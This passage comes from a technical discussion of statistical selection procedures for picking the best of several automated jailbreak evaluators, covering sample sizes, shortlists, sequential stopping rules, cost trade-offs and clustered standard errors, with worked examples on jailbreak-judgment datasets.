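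For example, suppose six automated judges give marks from 0 to 100. The quality score is 100 minus the absolute difference between the judge's mark and the human mark, and the margin is 2 points. After 100 items, the least variable judge's quality scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so it needs 3.32² · 10² / 2² ≈ 280 items in total. A judge with a standard deviation of 15 needs about 620, and one with 20 needs about 1,100. Rinott's procedure never drops a method, so the most variable judge gets the most items even if the first 100 clearly show it is the worst.

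These calculations assume separate items for each judge. In 1986, Clark and Yang published a variant for results that are correlated across methods, which suits evaluators that judge the same items. It calculates the variance of the paired differences for each pair of methods, multiplies the largest by t²/δ², and runs every method on that many items. The value t is the 1 − α/(k − 1) quantile of the t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom, where α is the permitted error rate. For six methods, n₀ = 100 and 95% confidence, t is about 2.36. If each pair disagrees on 10% of items, the six yes-or-no evaluators need about 1,400 items.

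### Keeping every method that could still be the best

When there are too few items to pick one method reliably, a procedure can return a shortlist. Seal (1955), in *On a Class of Decision Procedures for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, proposed early rules for choosing a group that should contain the best candidate. The standard version is due to Shanti Gupta. It keeps every method whose observed score is within

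d = hσ√(2/n)

of the highest one, with the same h as before. The best method drops out only if some rival's observed score exceeds its own by more than d. No rival is truly better, so this requires a Z_i above h, which happens at most 5% of the time. The argument never uses δ. The shortlist therefore contains the best method with at least 95% probability however close the scores are.

For six evaluators on 400 items, d is about 4.7 points. JADES scored highest on JailbreakQR, at 92.3%, so every evaluator that scored above about 87.5% stays on the list, including StrongReject at 89.5% and HarmBench at 88.3%.

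A paired version, which makes better use of the shared items, drops a method if any rival beats it by more than c standard errors of their paired difference. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate equally among the comparisons with the best method's five rivals, so each gets 1% and c = 2.33. With 10% discordant items, the standard error is 1.58 points and the cut-off is about 3.7 points. HarmBench would drop out because it is 4.0 points behind JADES, while StrongReject would stay.

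Whether HarmBench drops out depends on how many of the 400 replies are discordant between JADES and HarmBench, which Mu does not report. Judging from the agreement rates, the number could be anywhere from 16 to 78. HarmBench drops out only if it is below about 48.

The shortlist contains the methods that the data could not rule out as the best. Some of them may be much worse than the best, so it is not safe to simply take the cheapest method on the list. HarmBench, for example, is attractive because it does not need a general-purpose language model. The separate-sets calculation keeps it on the list, but the 90% interval for its deficit against JADES extends to more than 7 points. With little data, the list is long. If all six evaluators were equally good, each would stay on it 95% of the time, and the average list would have 5.7 names.

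A shortlist can also be the first step of a longer procedure. *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015) describes one that screens out weak methods in two stages, then chooses among the rest in a third stage closely related to Rinott's procedure. If the screening drops the best method with probability at most α₁, and the last stage fails with probability at most α₂, the whole procedure picks a method within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂. A team that wants 95% overall could set α₁ and α₂ to 2.5% each.

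### Correct selection and good selection

The guarantee of correct selection doesn't cover cases where another method is within δ of the best. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, argue that this is a serious gap because users can't check whether the guarantee covers their case, and with many candidates it probably doesn't. A user might choose a smaller δ to make it more likely that the best method leads by at least that much. But with six evaluators, reducing δ from 2 points to 1 raises the number of items needed from 2,250 to about 9,000, even though the user doesn't care about differences under 2 points.

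One might expect a procedure that finds the best method when it leads by δ to do at least as well when there are several acceptable choices. Eckman and Henderson constructed a procedure for which this is false. It takes

n = 2(h + r)²σ² / δ²

items per method, where r is a constant that the designer picks. If the highest observed score exceeds the second-highest by more than rσ√(2/n), the procedure selects the leader. Otherwise it ignores the top two and picks at random from the rest.

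With six evaluators, a 2-point margin and r = 2, the procedure uses about 8,070 items per evaluator and requires an observed lead of about 0.94 points. If one evaluator has a true score of 90% and the others have 88%, it selects the best at least 95% of the time, as guaranteed. But if two evaluators are tied at 90% and the other four are at 80%, the top two observed scores will be within 0.94 points of each other about 95% of the time, and the procedure will then select one of the 80% evaluators, which is 10 points worse than the best. This doesn't violate Bechhofer's guarantee, which applies only when the best evaluator leads by at least the 2-point margin.

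Eckman and Henderson call this procedure contrived, and they prove that many ordinary procedures do guarantee good selection, provided that changing one method's true score leaves the distribution of the other methods' observed scores unchanged. Their proof starts with any set of true scores and lowers every other method that is within δ of the best until it is exactly δ behind. The best method now leads by at least δ, so with at least 95% probability it has the highest observed score and therefore beats all the methods that were bad to begin with. Lowering the other good methods did not affect those comparisons, so the best method also beats all the bad ones with at least 95% probability under the original scores. Whenever it does, the procedure selects either the best method or another good one.

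This covers Bechhofer's procedure and Rinott's. It also covers a 1957 procedure by Sobel and Huyett for yes-or-no results, which breaks ties at random.

The condition usually fails when a procedure drops weak methods during testing, because one method's score then affects which others remain. In an example that Eckman and Henderson repeat from the statistician Anthony Hayter, a procedure tests three methods, drops the lowest scorer, and then tests the remaining two for so long that the better one always wins. The best method loses only if both others outscore it in the first round. Improving the worst method makes that more likely, so it raises the second-best method's chance of winning. The example rules out a natural way of proving that such procedures make good selections often enough, though it doesn't prove that they fail to. Eckman and Henderson report that the published proofs of good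 selection for two procedures of this kind were wrong.

If scores always lie between 0 and 1, good selection can be guaranteed without knowing the variance or assuming a normal distribution. This takes (2/δ²) · ln(2k/α) items per method, which makes it unlikely that the best method's score comes out more than δ/2 too low or a bad method's more than δ/2 too high. For six evaluators, a 2-point margin and 95% confidence, that is about 27,400 items per method, roughly 12 times Bechhofer's number.

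The results often support a stronger claim than "within δ of the best". *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* (Fabian, 1962) found that the observed lead can tighten the guarantee. On 400 items, there is a 95% chance that no rival gains more than 4.7 points on the truly best evaluator by luck. JADES led the runner-up by 2.75 points. If another evaluator were truly the best, luck would have to account for both that lead and JADES's true deficit, so with 95% confidence the deficit is at most 4.7 − 2.75, or about 2 points.

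So a user with a margin of 2 points can be about 95% confident that JADES is an acceptable choice among the six, at least for reproducing these labels. If the paired cut-off of 3.7 points applied, JADES would be at most about 0.9 points worse than the best method.

A 95% guarantee of good selection doesn't limit how bad the selection is in the other 5% of cases. An alternative is to limit the average shortfall, the expected difference between the best method's true score and the selected method's. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, note that the probability of good selection is at least 1 minus the average shortfall divided by the margin δ. With a margin of 2 points, an average shortfall of 0.1 points is therefore enough to guarantee 95%. They call this bound quite loose, because a procedure can achieve 95% with a considerably larger average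 shortfall.

### Proving that the winner leads by the margin

Every procedure that selects a single method will pick one even when the methods are equally good. Suppose six evaluators all have a true agreement rate of 90%, and each judges a separate set of 400 items. Each evaluator wins about one time in six. The winner finishes 0.9 percentage points ahead of the runner-up on average, and at least 2 points ahead in about 11% of cases. Its observed score also tends to exceed its true agreement rate. None of these selections is a mistake, because the evaluators are equally good. But being selected by a procedure with a 95% guarantee is no evidence that an evaluator leads the others by δ.

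Hong and colleagues explain Bechhofer's procedure as a set of hypothesis tests. For each method, the null hypothesis is that some other method leads it by at least δ, and the alternative is that it leads all the others by more than δ. Cases in between belong to neither hypothesis. The procedure assumes that there is a lead of δ and works out which method has it, so checking whether the lead exists requires a separate test.

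That test can use the same results. For the winner W and each rival i, calculate the paired difference D_i in W's favour and its standard error SE_i. The user may claim that W is superior to all the others by the margin if

D_i − c · SE_i > δ for every rival i.

If the user had named W before seeing any results, c = 1.645 would be enough, however many rivals there were. If the claim is false, there is at least one rival that W does not lead by more than δ. The user would make the false claim only if W passed the test against that rival, which happens at most 5% of the time.

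But we picked W from the results, and any of the six evaluators could have been picked. Dividing the 5% by six allows 0.83% for each possible winner, which gives c = 2.39 and keeps the chance of making a false claim about any of them to at most 5%. This correction is cautious, because when the standard errors are small compared with δ, only the true best evaluator has a realistic chance of passing, and c near 1.645 would be enough.

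A user may want to report which rivals the winner beats by the margin, even if it doesn't beat them all. Each of those statements then has to be reliable on its own. With six methods, there are 30 possible statements of the form "A leads B by more than δ", so a Bonferroni correction allows each a 0.17% chance of error and raises c to 2.94.

The table shows how many items it takes to prove the full claim, assuming a 2-point margin, 10% discordant items for every pair, c = 2.39 and an 80% chance of success.

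| True lead of the best evaluator | Items if only one rival is close | Items if all five rivals are equally close |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 points | 18,500 | 27,200 |
| 4 points | 2,580 | 3,800 |
| 6 points | 630 | 930 |

With the same discordance, the 95% selection guarantee needed about 1,250 items.

Even in a comparison with StrongReject alone, the JailbreakQR results could not establish that JADES leads by more than 2 points, so JADES fails this stricter test too. If 10% of items were discordant, the results would not establish such a lead over HarmBench either, even if the user had chosen these two evaluators in advance.

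A team can plan for both claims by selecting a winner and then testing it on the same items. If each step has a 5% error rate, both conclusions are correct with at least 90% probability, and allowing 2.5% for each raises this to 95%. If the winner fails the margin test, the team can still use it, with the guarantee of good selection. The team should decide at the start whether it also wants to publish the stronger claim. With 1,250 items, a true lead of 4 points and one close rival, the margin test at c = 2.39 would succeed only about 44% of the time.

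## Collecting results in rounds and stopping early

A team that commits to 1,250 labelled items pays for all of them, even if one evaluator is far ahead after 300. Labelling in batches and stopping once the winner is clear would be cheaper. But Bechhofer's guarantee and the ordinary tests assume that the team fixes the number of items in advance and looks at the results once. They are no longer valid if the team looks repeatedly and stops as soon as it finds a winner.

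### What repeated testing does to the error rate

Suppose two evaluators are equally good, and a team labels 2,000 items in 20 batches of 100. After each batch it runs an ordinary two-sided test on all the items so far, and it announces a winner as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. A single test at the end would produce a false winner 5% of the time. Repeated tests do so more often:

| Equally spaced tests | Chance of a false winner |
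|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The chance of a false positive rises by less than 5 points with each additional test, because each test reuses the earlier items. But it approaches 100% if the team keeps labelling and testing indefinitely, because random variation eventually pushes the difference past any fixed number of standard errors.

Zouhar and colleagues, who study how to divide human grading between models, tried a rule of this kind, among other methods. After every round, it tests the worst model against the next worst and drops the worst if the p-value is below, say, 0.05. That threshold doesn't keep the chance of wrongly dropping a model to 5% or less.

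Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests would restore the guarantee, but it would require more items than necessary because the tests overlap so much. Sequential selection procedures instead use a boundary that limits the overall chance of error across all the checks.

### The Kim and Nelson procedure

The best-known of these procedures, published by Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson in 2001, drops methods one by one until a single method is left. Hong and colleagues give the steps:

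1. Fix the margin δ, the permitted error rate α and a first-stage size n₀. Run all k methods on the same n₀ items.
2. For every pair of methods i and j, calculate S², the variance of their paired differences on those items.
3. Calculate h² = (n₀ − 1) · [ (2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1 ].
4. After n items, drop method i if its average is below that of any surviving method j by more than W = (δ/2n) · (h²S²/δ² − n), or by any amount once W has fallen to zero.
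5. If more than one method survives, run the survivors on another item and return to step 4. Select the last survivor.

For six evaluators, a first stage of 50 items, δ = 2 points and α = 5%, h² is about 8.48. If the paired variance S² is 0.10 for every pair, the boundary reaches zero at h²S²/δ², or about 2,120 items. Any evaluator still behind at that point drops out.

The rule is easier to follow if we count matches with the reference labels instead of using percentages. Multiplying W by n gives h²S²/2δ − δn/2, which here is 21.2 − n/100. An evaluator can therefore trail by about 21 matches at the start, and this allowance shrinks by one match for every 100 items. On a graph of one evaluator's running lead over another, the allowance in both directions forms a triangle that narrows as n grows.

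| Items labelled | Matches behind that an evaluator can be | The same in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.7 | 41.4 |
| 200 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 17.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

The height of the triangle comes from an argument behind an earlier procedure by Edward Paulson. Take the truly best method and a rival that is at least δ worse. The best method's running lead grows by at least δ per item on average. The line that would eliminate it starts a matches below zero and rises by only δ/2 per item, so the best method tends to move away from it. For normally distributed results, the chance that bad luck ever carries the best method across the line is at most

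e^(−aδ/S²).

Splitting a total error rate of 5% equally among five rivals allows 1% for each, and solving for a gives 23.0 matches. Kim and Nelson use Fabian's tighter 1974 bound, which would lower a to 19.6, but allowing for a variance estimated from only 50 items raises it to 21.2. Because the bound covers the entire path, the team may check the results after every item or after every hundred.

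On the 400 items of JailbreakQR, an evaluator is dropped only if it trails by more than about 4.3 points. StrongReject is 11 matches (2.75 points) behind JADES and HarmBench is 16 (4 points) behind, so both stay in. If their deficits kept growing at the same rate, HarmBench would be dropped after about 425 items and StrongReject after about 570. With the same discordance, the paired shortlist for a fixed 400 items had a cut-off of 3.7 points and would have dropped HarmBench. The sequential cut-off is wider at 400 items because it also has to allow for all the other checks.

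The result depends on the assumed variance. If JADES and HarmBench were discordant on at most 38 of the 400 replies, a variance estimate based on those replies would be low enough for HarmBench to drop out. For StrongReject, the limit is 27 discordant replies.

The first stage shouldn't be too small. With 10 items instead of 50, the boundary would close at about 3,120 items. Even 50 items give only a rough estimate of the variance when verdicts are yes-or-no, because at 10% discordance each pair has only about five discordant items. In about one first stage in nine, a given pair would have two or fewer discordant items, and its boundary would then close before 900 items.

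Kim and Nelson's procedure typically eliminates an evaluator exactly 2 points behind the best after about 700 items, and one 4 points behind after about 425. Bechhofer's procedure needed about 1,250 paired items. But if two evaluators are nearly tied, Kim and Nelson's procedure can need as many as 2,120 items. It guarantees a correct selection only when the best evaluator leads by at least δ.

Dieker and Kim (2021), in *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures*, explain that the procedure also takes many more observations than necessary when there are many rivals, because splitting the error rate equally among them gives a poor approximation. They propose a rule that compares all the surviving methods at once instead of in pairs. In their experiments, it needed far fewer observations and kept the probability of correct selection close to the target or above it. However, they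 couldn't prove the guarantee, and their rule assumes that the methods' results are independent. Results from evaluators that judge the same replies aren't independent, so Kim and Nelson's procedure, which works with paired differences, suits them better.

*Ranking and Selection* (2014) compared a later version of Kim and Nelson's procedure with a new Bayesian one that also allows for correlated results. In many cases the Kim–Nelson version hadn't finished after 120,000 trials, and it needed many more trials than the Bayesian procedure even with a margin ten times as wide. Their stopping rules aren't equivalent, though, because the Bayesian procedure stops at a target posterior probability, which doesn't by itself guarantee an error rate.

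### Doing without an indifference zone

Weiwei Fan, Jeff Hong and Barry Nelson designed the 2016 procedure that finds the best method however small its lead. It compares pairs in the same way but replaces the closing triangle with a boundary that keeps widening. After n items, it drops a method that trails a survivor by more than

√( [c + ln(t + 1)] · (t + 1) ) / t,

where t = n/S² and c = −2 ln(2α/(k − 1)). Measured in matches, this boundary grows slightly faster than chance alone can carry the running difference, but more slowly than a real difference accumulates. Any real difference therefore crosses it eventually.

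The table compares the two procedures' boundaries for the six evaluators, again with a paired variance of 0.10.

| Items labelled | Kim and Nelson, δ = 2 points | Fan, Hong and Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 2,120 | 0 | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | Already finished | 1.4 points |

A rival 2 points behind would typically stay in the comparison for about 4,600 items instead of 700, and one 0.2 points behind would stay for about 585,000. Somebody who doesn't care about differences under 2 points would be collecting data for precision they don't need.

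Fan, Hong and Nelson also offer a version with a margin, which stops once the remaining differences are too small to matter. According to Hong and colleagues, this version guarantees good selection as well as correct selection, so it also covers two evaluators that are nearly tied. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (2025) describes later variants, including a 2024 family that works with or without a margin.

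### Spending a fixed budget

Often a team has a fixed budget and wants the most reliable choice it can get within it. In principle, the team could find the best way to spend the budget with dynamic programming, which decides what to sample next by considering all the decisions that could follow. Hong and colleagues explain that the exact solution is usually impossible to compute, so practical procedures approximate it. These procedures do not guarantee a bound on the probability of error. Researchers usually prove consistency instead, meaning that the procedure would find the best method if the budget grew without limit.

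Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in 1996, asks how somebody who already knew the true scores would divide the samples. The approximate answer gives each inferior method a number of samples proportional to

(σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of its results and Δ is how far it is behind the best. If two rivals are equally variable and trail by 2 and 4 points, the closer one gets four times as many samples. Nobody knows the true scores, so the procedure estimates them from the results so far and updates the allocation as more arrive.

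Machine-learning researchers call the same problem best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. The gambler usually wants to win as much as possible while playing, but in best-arm identification only the final choice counts. Some best-arm procedures aim for a stated probability of good selection, and others collect a fixed number of results. They usually assume that results are bounded, or at least no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution, whereas ranking and selection usually assumes normally distributed results with unknown variances.

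Successive halving is a simple fixed-budget example. It divides the budget equally among several rounds and drops the lower-scoring half of the methods after each. Suppose a team can afford 2,400 verdicts, enough for six evaluators to judge 400 replies each. With three rounds of 800 verdicts, all six evaluators would judge 133 replies each, then the top three would judge another 267 each, and then the top two another 400 each. The two finalists would each have judged 800 replies instead of 400, for the same total number of verdicts.

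### Weighing the cost of labels against the cost of a mistake

Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that a fixed error rate does not account for the price of an observation, and a fixed budget does not account for the value of a better choice. They propose measuring both in the same units, usually money, and minimising the expected total of the sampling cost and the loss from choosing an inferior method. The error rate then follows from these costs instead of being set in advance at a level such as 5%.

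Their simplest procedure compares two methods with a number of samples fixed beforehand. Let c be the cost of one observation and σ the standard deviation of a single paired difference, expressed in money. A very small gap costs little if the choice is wrong, and a very large one is hard to miss, so the expected loss is greatest for a gap in between. At that worst gap the choice is wrong 22.6% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.17σ/√n. Minimising cn + 0.17σ/√n gives

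n = (0.17σ / 2c)^(2/3).

For example, suppose a company will use an evaluator on 100,000 replies and loses 50 cents for each wrong label, so a point of agreement is worth $500. Switching evaluators costs nothing, each reference label costs $2, and the paired variance is 0.10. The formula then gives only 77 items, with a labeling cost of about $150 and a worst-case expected loss of about $310. A fixed-size procedure that guarantees a 95% chance of choosing the better evaluator when the two differ by at least 2 points would need about 680 items, or $1,350 in labels. That is more than the $1,000 the company would lose by choosing an evaluator that is 2 points worse.

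If the company had 10 million replies to label, the formula would give about 1,650 items. The chance of a wrong choice at a 2-point gap would then be about 0.5%, a much stricter standard than the usual 5%.

Deciding whether to continue as results come in can reduce the total cost further. In a Bayesian example with the same kind of trade-off, Chick and colleagues found that the best fixed sample size was 207. A procedure that decided after each observation whether another was worth its cost needed 119 observations on average and roughly halved the expected total cost. The number of observations varied between runs with a standard deviation of 164.

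A defender of fixed error rates can reply that these costs differ between readers of a published comparison, whereas a 95% guarantee means the same to all of them. An error rate of 22.6% might be acceptable for one company's purchase, but other people couldn't rely on the result, even if the errors cost little on average. The loss from missing a reply that contains dangerous instructions may also be hard to express in money.

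Chick and colleagues found that the worst-case expected cost of their two-stage approach is infinite unless the variance of the results is limited, so the user has to supply or estimate a limit. In simulations with five alternatives, a two-stage version that simply used the estimated variances did reasonably well in every setting. The fully sequential version, which has no guarantee, sometimes stopped too early. When observations were very cheap, its total cost could be higher than that of Kim and Nelson's procedure, which doesn't take costs into account. Chick and colleagues attribute this to a stopping rule that looks only one observation ahead.

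The argument is strongest for a private choice with known costs, such as the company's. A team that needs a fixed error rate of 5% can still use the calculation to check whether that rate makes sense with its margin.

### Dividing human grading between models

In an August 2026 study, Zouhar and colleagues measured how much uneven allocation helps in practice by replaying 37 human grading campaigns from an annual translation competition between 2023 and 2025. The campaigns averaged 15 models and 570 items each, and together contained about 290,000 human scores. Each simulated evaluation began with five items for every model, and an allocation rule then determined which model to score next.

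Zouhar and colleagues measured quality with a version of Kendall's τ that gives far more weight to the top of the ranking. They calculated it against the ranking from all the human scores and averaged it over different budgets and 100 random repetitions. The table also gives the ordinary τ, which weights all places equally.

| Allocation rule | Weighted τ | Ordinary τ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for every model | 0.924 | 0.892 |
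| Random choice, with probability proportional to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Dropping the worst model after each phase | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Dropping the worst model when p < 0.05 | 0.931 | 0.898 |
| Looking one step ahead with access to all the scores | 0.951 | 0.894 |

Choosing models in proportion to 1/rank removed about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. It did as well as the last rule, which can't be used in practice because it needs the answers in advance. Most of the gain came from putting less effort into the weaker models, so the ranking of all the models became slightly worse. On an artificial dataset with yes-or-no scores, the same rule raised the weighted τ from 0.938 to 0.979.

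The order of the items also mattered. When graders saw the easiest translations first, models with few scores had results only on easy items, and the weighted τ for the 1/rank rule fell from 0.951 to 0.849. Estimating each item's difficulty and correcting for it raised τ to 0.903. Procedures like Kim and Nelson's avoid this problem because all survivors have judged the same items, but a team should still shuffle its items so that the early ones are typical.

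These are averages over past campaigns and do not guarantee an error rate. The reference ranking also comes from the same human scores that the rules sampled. Still, the competition's organisers adopted dynamic allocation for their live human grading in 2026. Zouhar and colleagues warn that graders who see more and more good translations may gradually change their standards.

### What elimination saves when evaluators share labels

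In a translation campaign, each model produces its own translations, which graders must score separately, so dropping a weak model saves grading time. Evaluators, however, all judge the same replies, so one human label per reply serves them all. The number of labels therefore depends only on how long the last two evaluators stay in the comparison.

Suppose labeling a reply costs $2 and an evaluator's verdict on it costs 1 cent. Four of six evaluators drop out after 200 replies, and the fifth after 700. The labels cost $1,400 and the verdicts $22. Dropping the four weak evaluators early saves 2,000 verdicts, or $20. Stopping at 700 replies instead of the planned 1,250 saves $1,100 in labels.

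An allocation rule that treats every verdict as equally expensive can even increase the total cost. In the successive halving example, the six evaluators gave 2,400 verdicts in total with or without halving. But with halving, the finalists judged 800 replies instead of 400, so the cost of labels doubled from $800 to $1,600. When verdicts are cheap, it is better to run every evaluator on every labelled reply and focus on deciding when to stop.

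Eliminating evaluators saves labels if the team labels only the replies on which the remaining evaluators disagree. If six evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts and each of the 15 pairs disagrees on 10% of replies, the average reply has 1.5 disagreeing pairs. A reply that splits the evaluators has between 5 disagreeing pairs (one against five) and 9 (three against three), so between 17% and 30% of replies need a label. The share falls to 15% with three evaluators left and 10% with two.

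In the same example, the first 200 replies would need 33 to 60 labels and the next 500 would need 50, so labeling would cost about $170 to $220 in total instead of $1,400. Keeping all six evaluators to the end would add 33 to 100 labels. Kim and Nelson's procedure can run on these labels alone. But a team can't tell from the disputed replies how often each evaluator is right overall, so if it wants to publish the winner's agreement rate, it also has to label a random sample of the rest.

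Dropping methods early saves more when they are expensive to run. A judge that splits each request into sub-questions, as JADES does, may make many calls to a large model for every reply. A whole safety suite has its own prompts and needs its own conversations with the models under test, so dropping one early saves the full cost of running the rest of it.

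## When results are not independent

The guarantees so far assume that each labelled reply is drawn independently from a large population. Real results depend on one another in two ways. Evaluators that judge the same replies tend to fail on the same hard ones, which usually makes the estimated difference between them more precise. But replies to the same question or from the same attack resemble each other, so 400 of them may carry much less information than 400 unrelated replies.

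### Methods that judge the same items

The earlier formula for the standard error of a paired difference also shows how many items pairing saves. If each evaluator's result on an item has variance σ² and the two results have correlation r, the paired difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r). With separate sets of items, the variance would be 2σ², so pairing multiplies the number of items needed by 1 − r. At 90% agreement, 2σ² is 0.18, and a correlation of 0.44 reduces it to the 0.10 used in the earlier examples.

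Miller's explanation of this correlation in models also applies to evaluators. An evaluator's result on an item has an expected part, which reflects how hard the item is for that evaluator, and a random part, which changes from run to run. The random parts of two evaluators' results are unrelated, so any correlation between the results comes from the expected parts.

Pairing can also widen the interval. Suppose a strict evaluator errs only by missing jailbreaks, and a lenient one errs only by raising false alarms. Their errors never coincide, so if each is wrong on 10% of replies, 20% of replies are discordant and the paired variance is about 0.20. The separate-sets formula would give 0.18, making the interval slightly too narrow.

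Pairing usually reduces the number of questions needed to compare models substantially. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons between five open models on four benchmarks. The separate-sets calculation required 1.3 to 5.4 times as many questions as the paired one, with a median of 2.15.

### Items that belong together

Suppose n items come in clusters of m, and any two results in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The sum of a cluster's results has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

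mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

There are n/m independent clusters, so the variance of the grand total is nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 work on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of items, which is n if ρ is 0 and n/m if ρ is 1, because each cluster then counts as a single observation.

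Miller found large design effects in practice. His clustered standard error uses the correlations in the data instead of assuming a single ρ. The table compares it with the ordinary standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Each effective sample size is the actual sample size divided by the squared ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number of questions |
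|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 questions, each in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less information about a model's average score.

To compare two methods, Miller applies the same correction to the paired differences. If d_ic is the paired difference on item i of cluster c, and D is the average difference, then

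SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − D) ]² ).

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring. If most of them have the same sign, they accumulate and the standard error grows.

Two later papers offer alternatives to Miller's standard error. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole clusters instead of single items. (Miller's threefold increase comes from questions that share a passage, although Chandrahas attributes it to repeated answers to one question.) *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model, which compares several models at once and gives each cluster its own random shift. The mixed-effects model assumes similar correlation in every cluster, so if its standard error differs much from Miller's, some clusters may be far more uniform than others.

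For a comparison, ρ has to be the correlation of the paired differences, not of the scores. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The study did not apply this correction when comparing models because every model had answered the same prompts, and a prompt that lowers every model's score equally does not affect the differences between them.

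Clustering remains a problem when one method's lead varies between clusters. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. He checked whether the test had enough questions to detect a gap the size of the one between each pair of neighbouring models 80% of the time. It had too few for four of the nine gaps when he treated the questions as independent, and too few for six when he treated each subject as a cluster.

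The median design effect was 1.88, but the design effect was 31.5 for the models in fourth and fifth place, whose 6.6-point gap was the widest of the nine. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 if the subjects are a sample of possible subjects, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap.

These results depend on the choice of clusters. When Kotawala grouped the questions at random, the count returned to four, and when he grouped them by difficulty, all nine gaps were unresolved. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing cultural values in language models, cites earlier work showing that clusters should follow from how the data were sampled, not from correlation alone. Clustering by subject is reasonable if the claim extends to new subjects. Clustering by difficulty is harder to justify, because few people build a test by picking difficulty levels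 at random. If the claim is only about the 14 subjects in the test, the differences between them are part of what the test measures, and no correction for sampling subjects is needed.

### What the jailbreak comparison can support

The 400 pairs in JailbreakQR come from 260 questions, five attack types and four target models. All possible combinations would give 5,200 pairs. If the 400 are a random sample of those, a typical pair shares its question with about 1.5 others, its attack type with about 79 and its target model with about 99. The table shows the effective number of replies for two assumed values of ρ.

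| The claim extends to new... | Clusters | Effective replies, ρ = 0.02 | Effective replies, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Up to 260 | 389 | 349 |
| Attack types | 5 | 155 | 45 |
| Target models | 4 | 134 | 37 |

Sharing questions hardly matters, but even a weak correlation between results within an attack type removes most of the information the results give about new attack types. Mu doesn't report results by attack type, so readers can't estimate this correlation, ρ.

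Suppose each of the five attack types has 80 replies and we treat each type as one observation. If JADES's leads over StrongReject on the five types are 8, 5, 1, −1 and −2 matches, the total is 11, as in the real data. In percentage points, the leads are 10, 6.25, 1.25, −1.25 and −2.5. Their average is 2.75 points, with a standard deviation of 5.3 and a standard error of 5.3/√5, or about 2.35.

With only five observations, the 90% interval uses the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.13. The interval runs from −2.3 to 7.8 points, compared with 0.1 to 5.4 when the 41 discordant replies were treated as independent. JADES was non-inferior to StrongReject at a margin of 2 points in the earlier calculation, but this split would not support the same claim for new attack types because the interval extends below −2.

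Miller's formula gives a standard error of only 2.1 points for the same split. With the usual multiplier of 1.645, the interval runs from −0.7 to 6.2, which would wrongly appear to establish non-inferiority. *GYROval* repeats the standard warning that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that a common minimum is about 50 clusters. Resampling whole clusters doesn't solve this, because five attacks give little evidence of how much attacks vary.

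Five observations provide little evidence. If neither evaluator were better and each were equally likely to lead on any attack or target model, JADES would lead on all five attacks with probability 1/32, or about 3%, and on all four target models with probability 1/16, or about 6%. A test that only counts which evaluator leads could therefore never reach the 5% level with four target models.

JailMeter-Eva covers eight attack types, one of which is also in JailbreakQR, so the two datasets together cover twelve. All 330 of its replies come from one target model, GPT-4o mini, so this dataset alone cannot show how the evaluators' ranking varies between target models.

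A larger set of labels doesn't necessarily have more clusters. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, calibrates its automated judges on 859 labelled responses. These cover 10 attacks and 12 systems but only 15 original prompts, or about 57 responses per prompt. If ρ within prompts is 0.05, the 859 responses are equivalent to about 225 independent responses for a claim about new prompts, while JailbreakQR's 400 are equivalent to about 370. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and a single reviewer then labelled the rest, so that reviewer's habits affect nearly all of the reference labels.

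*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) raises the same problem for safety suites whose prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. Before paying for labels, a team can check for this by counting the templates as well as the prompts.

### Shared judge models and related models

Five of Mu's six evaluators shared a judge model, so they probably fail on more of the same replies. That overlap would narrow the intervals for the differences between them. HarmBench's errors probably overlap less with theirs.

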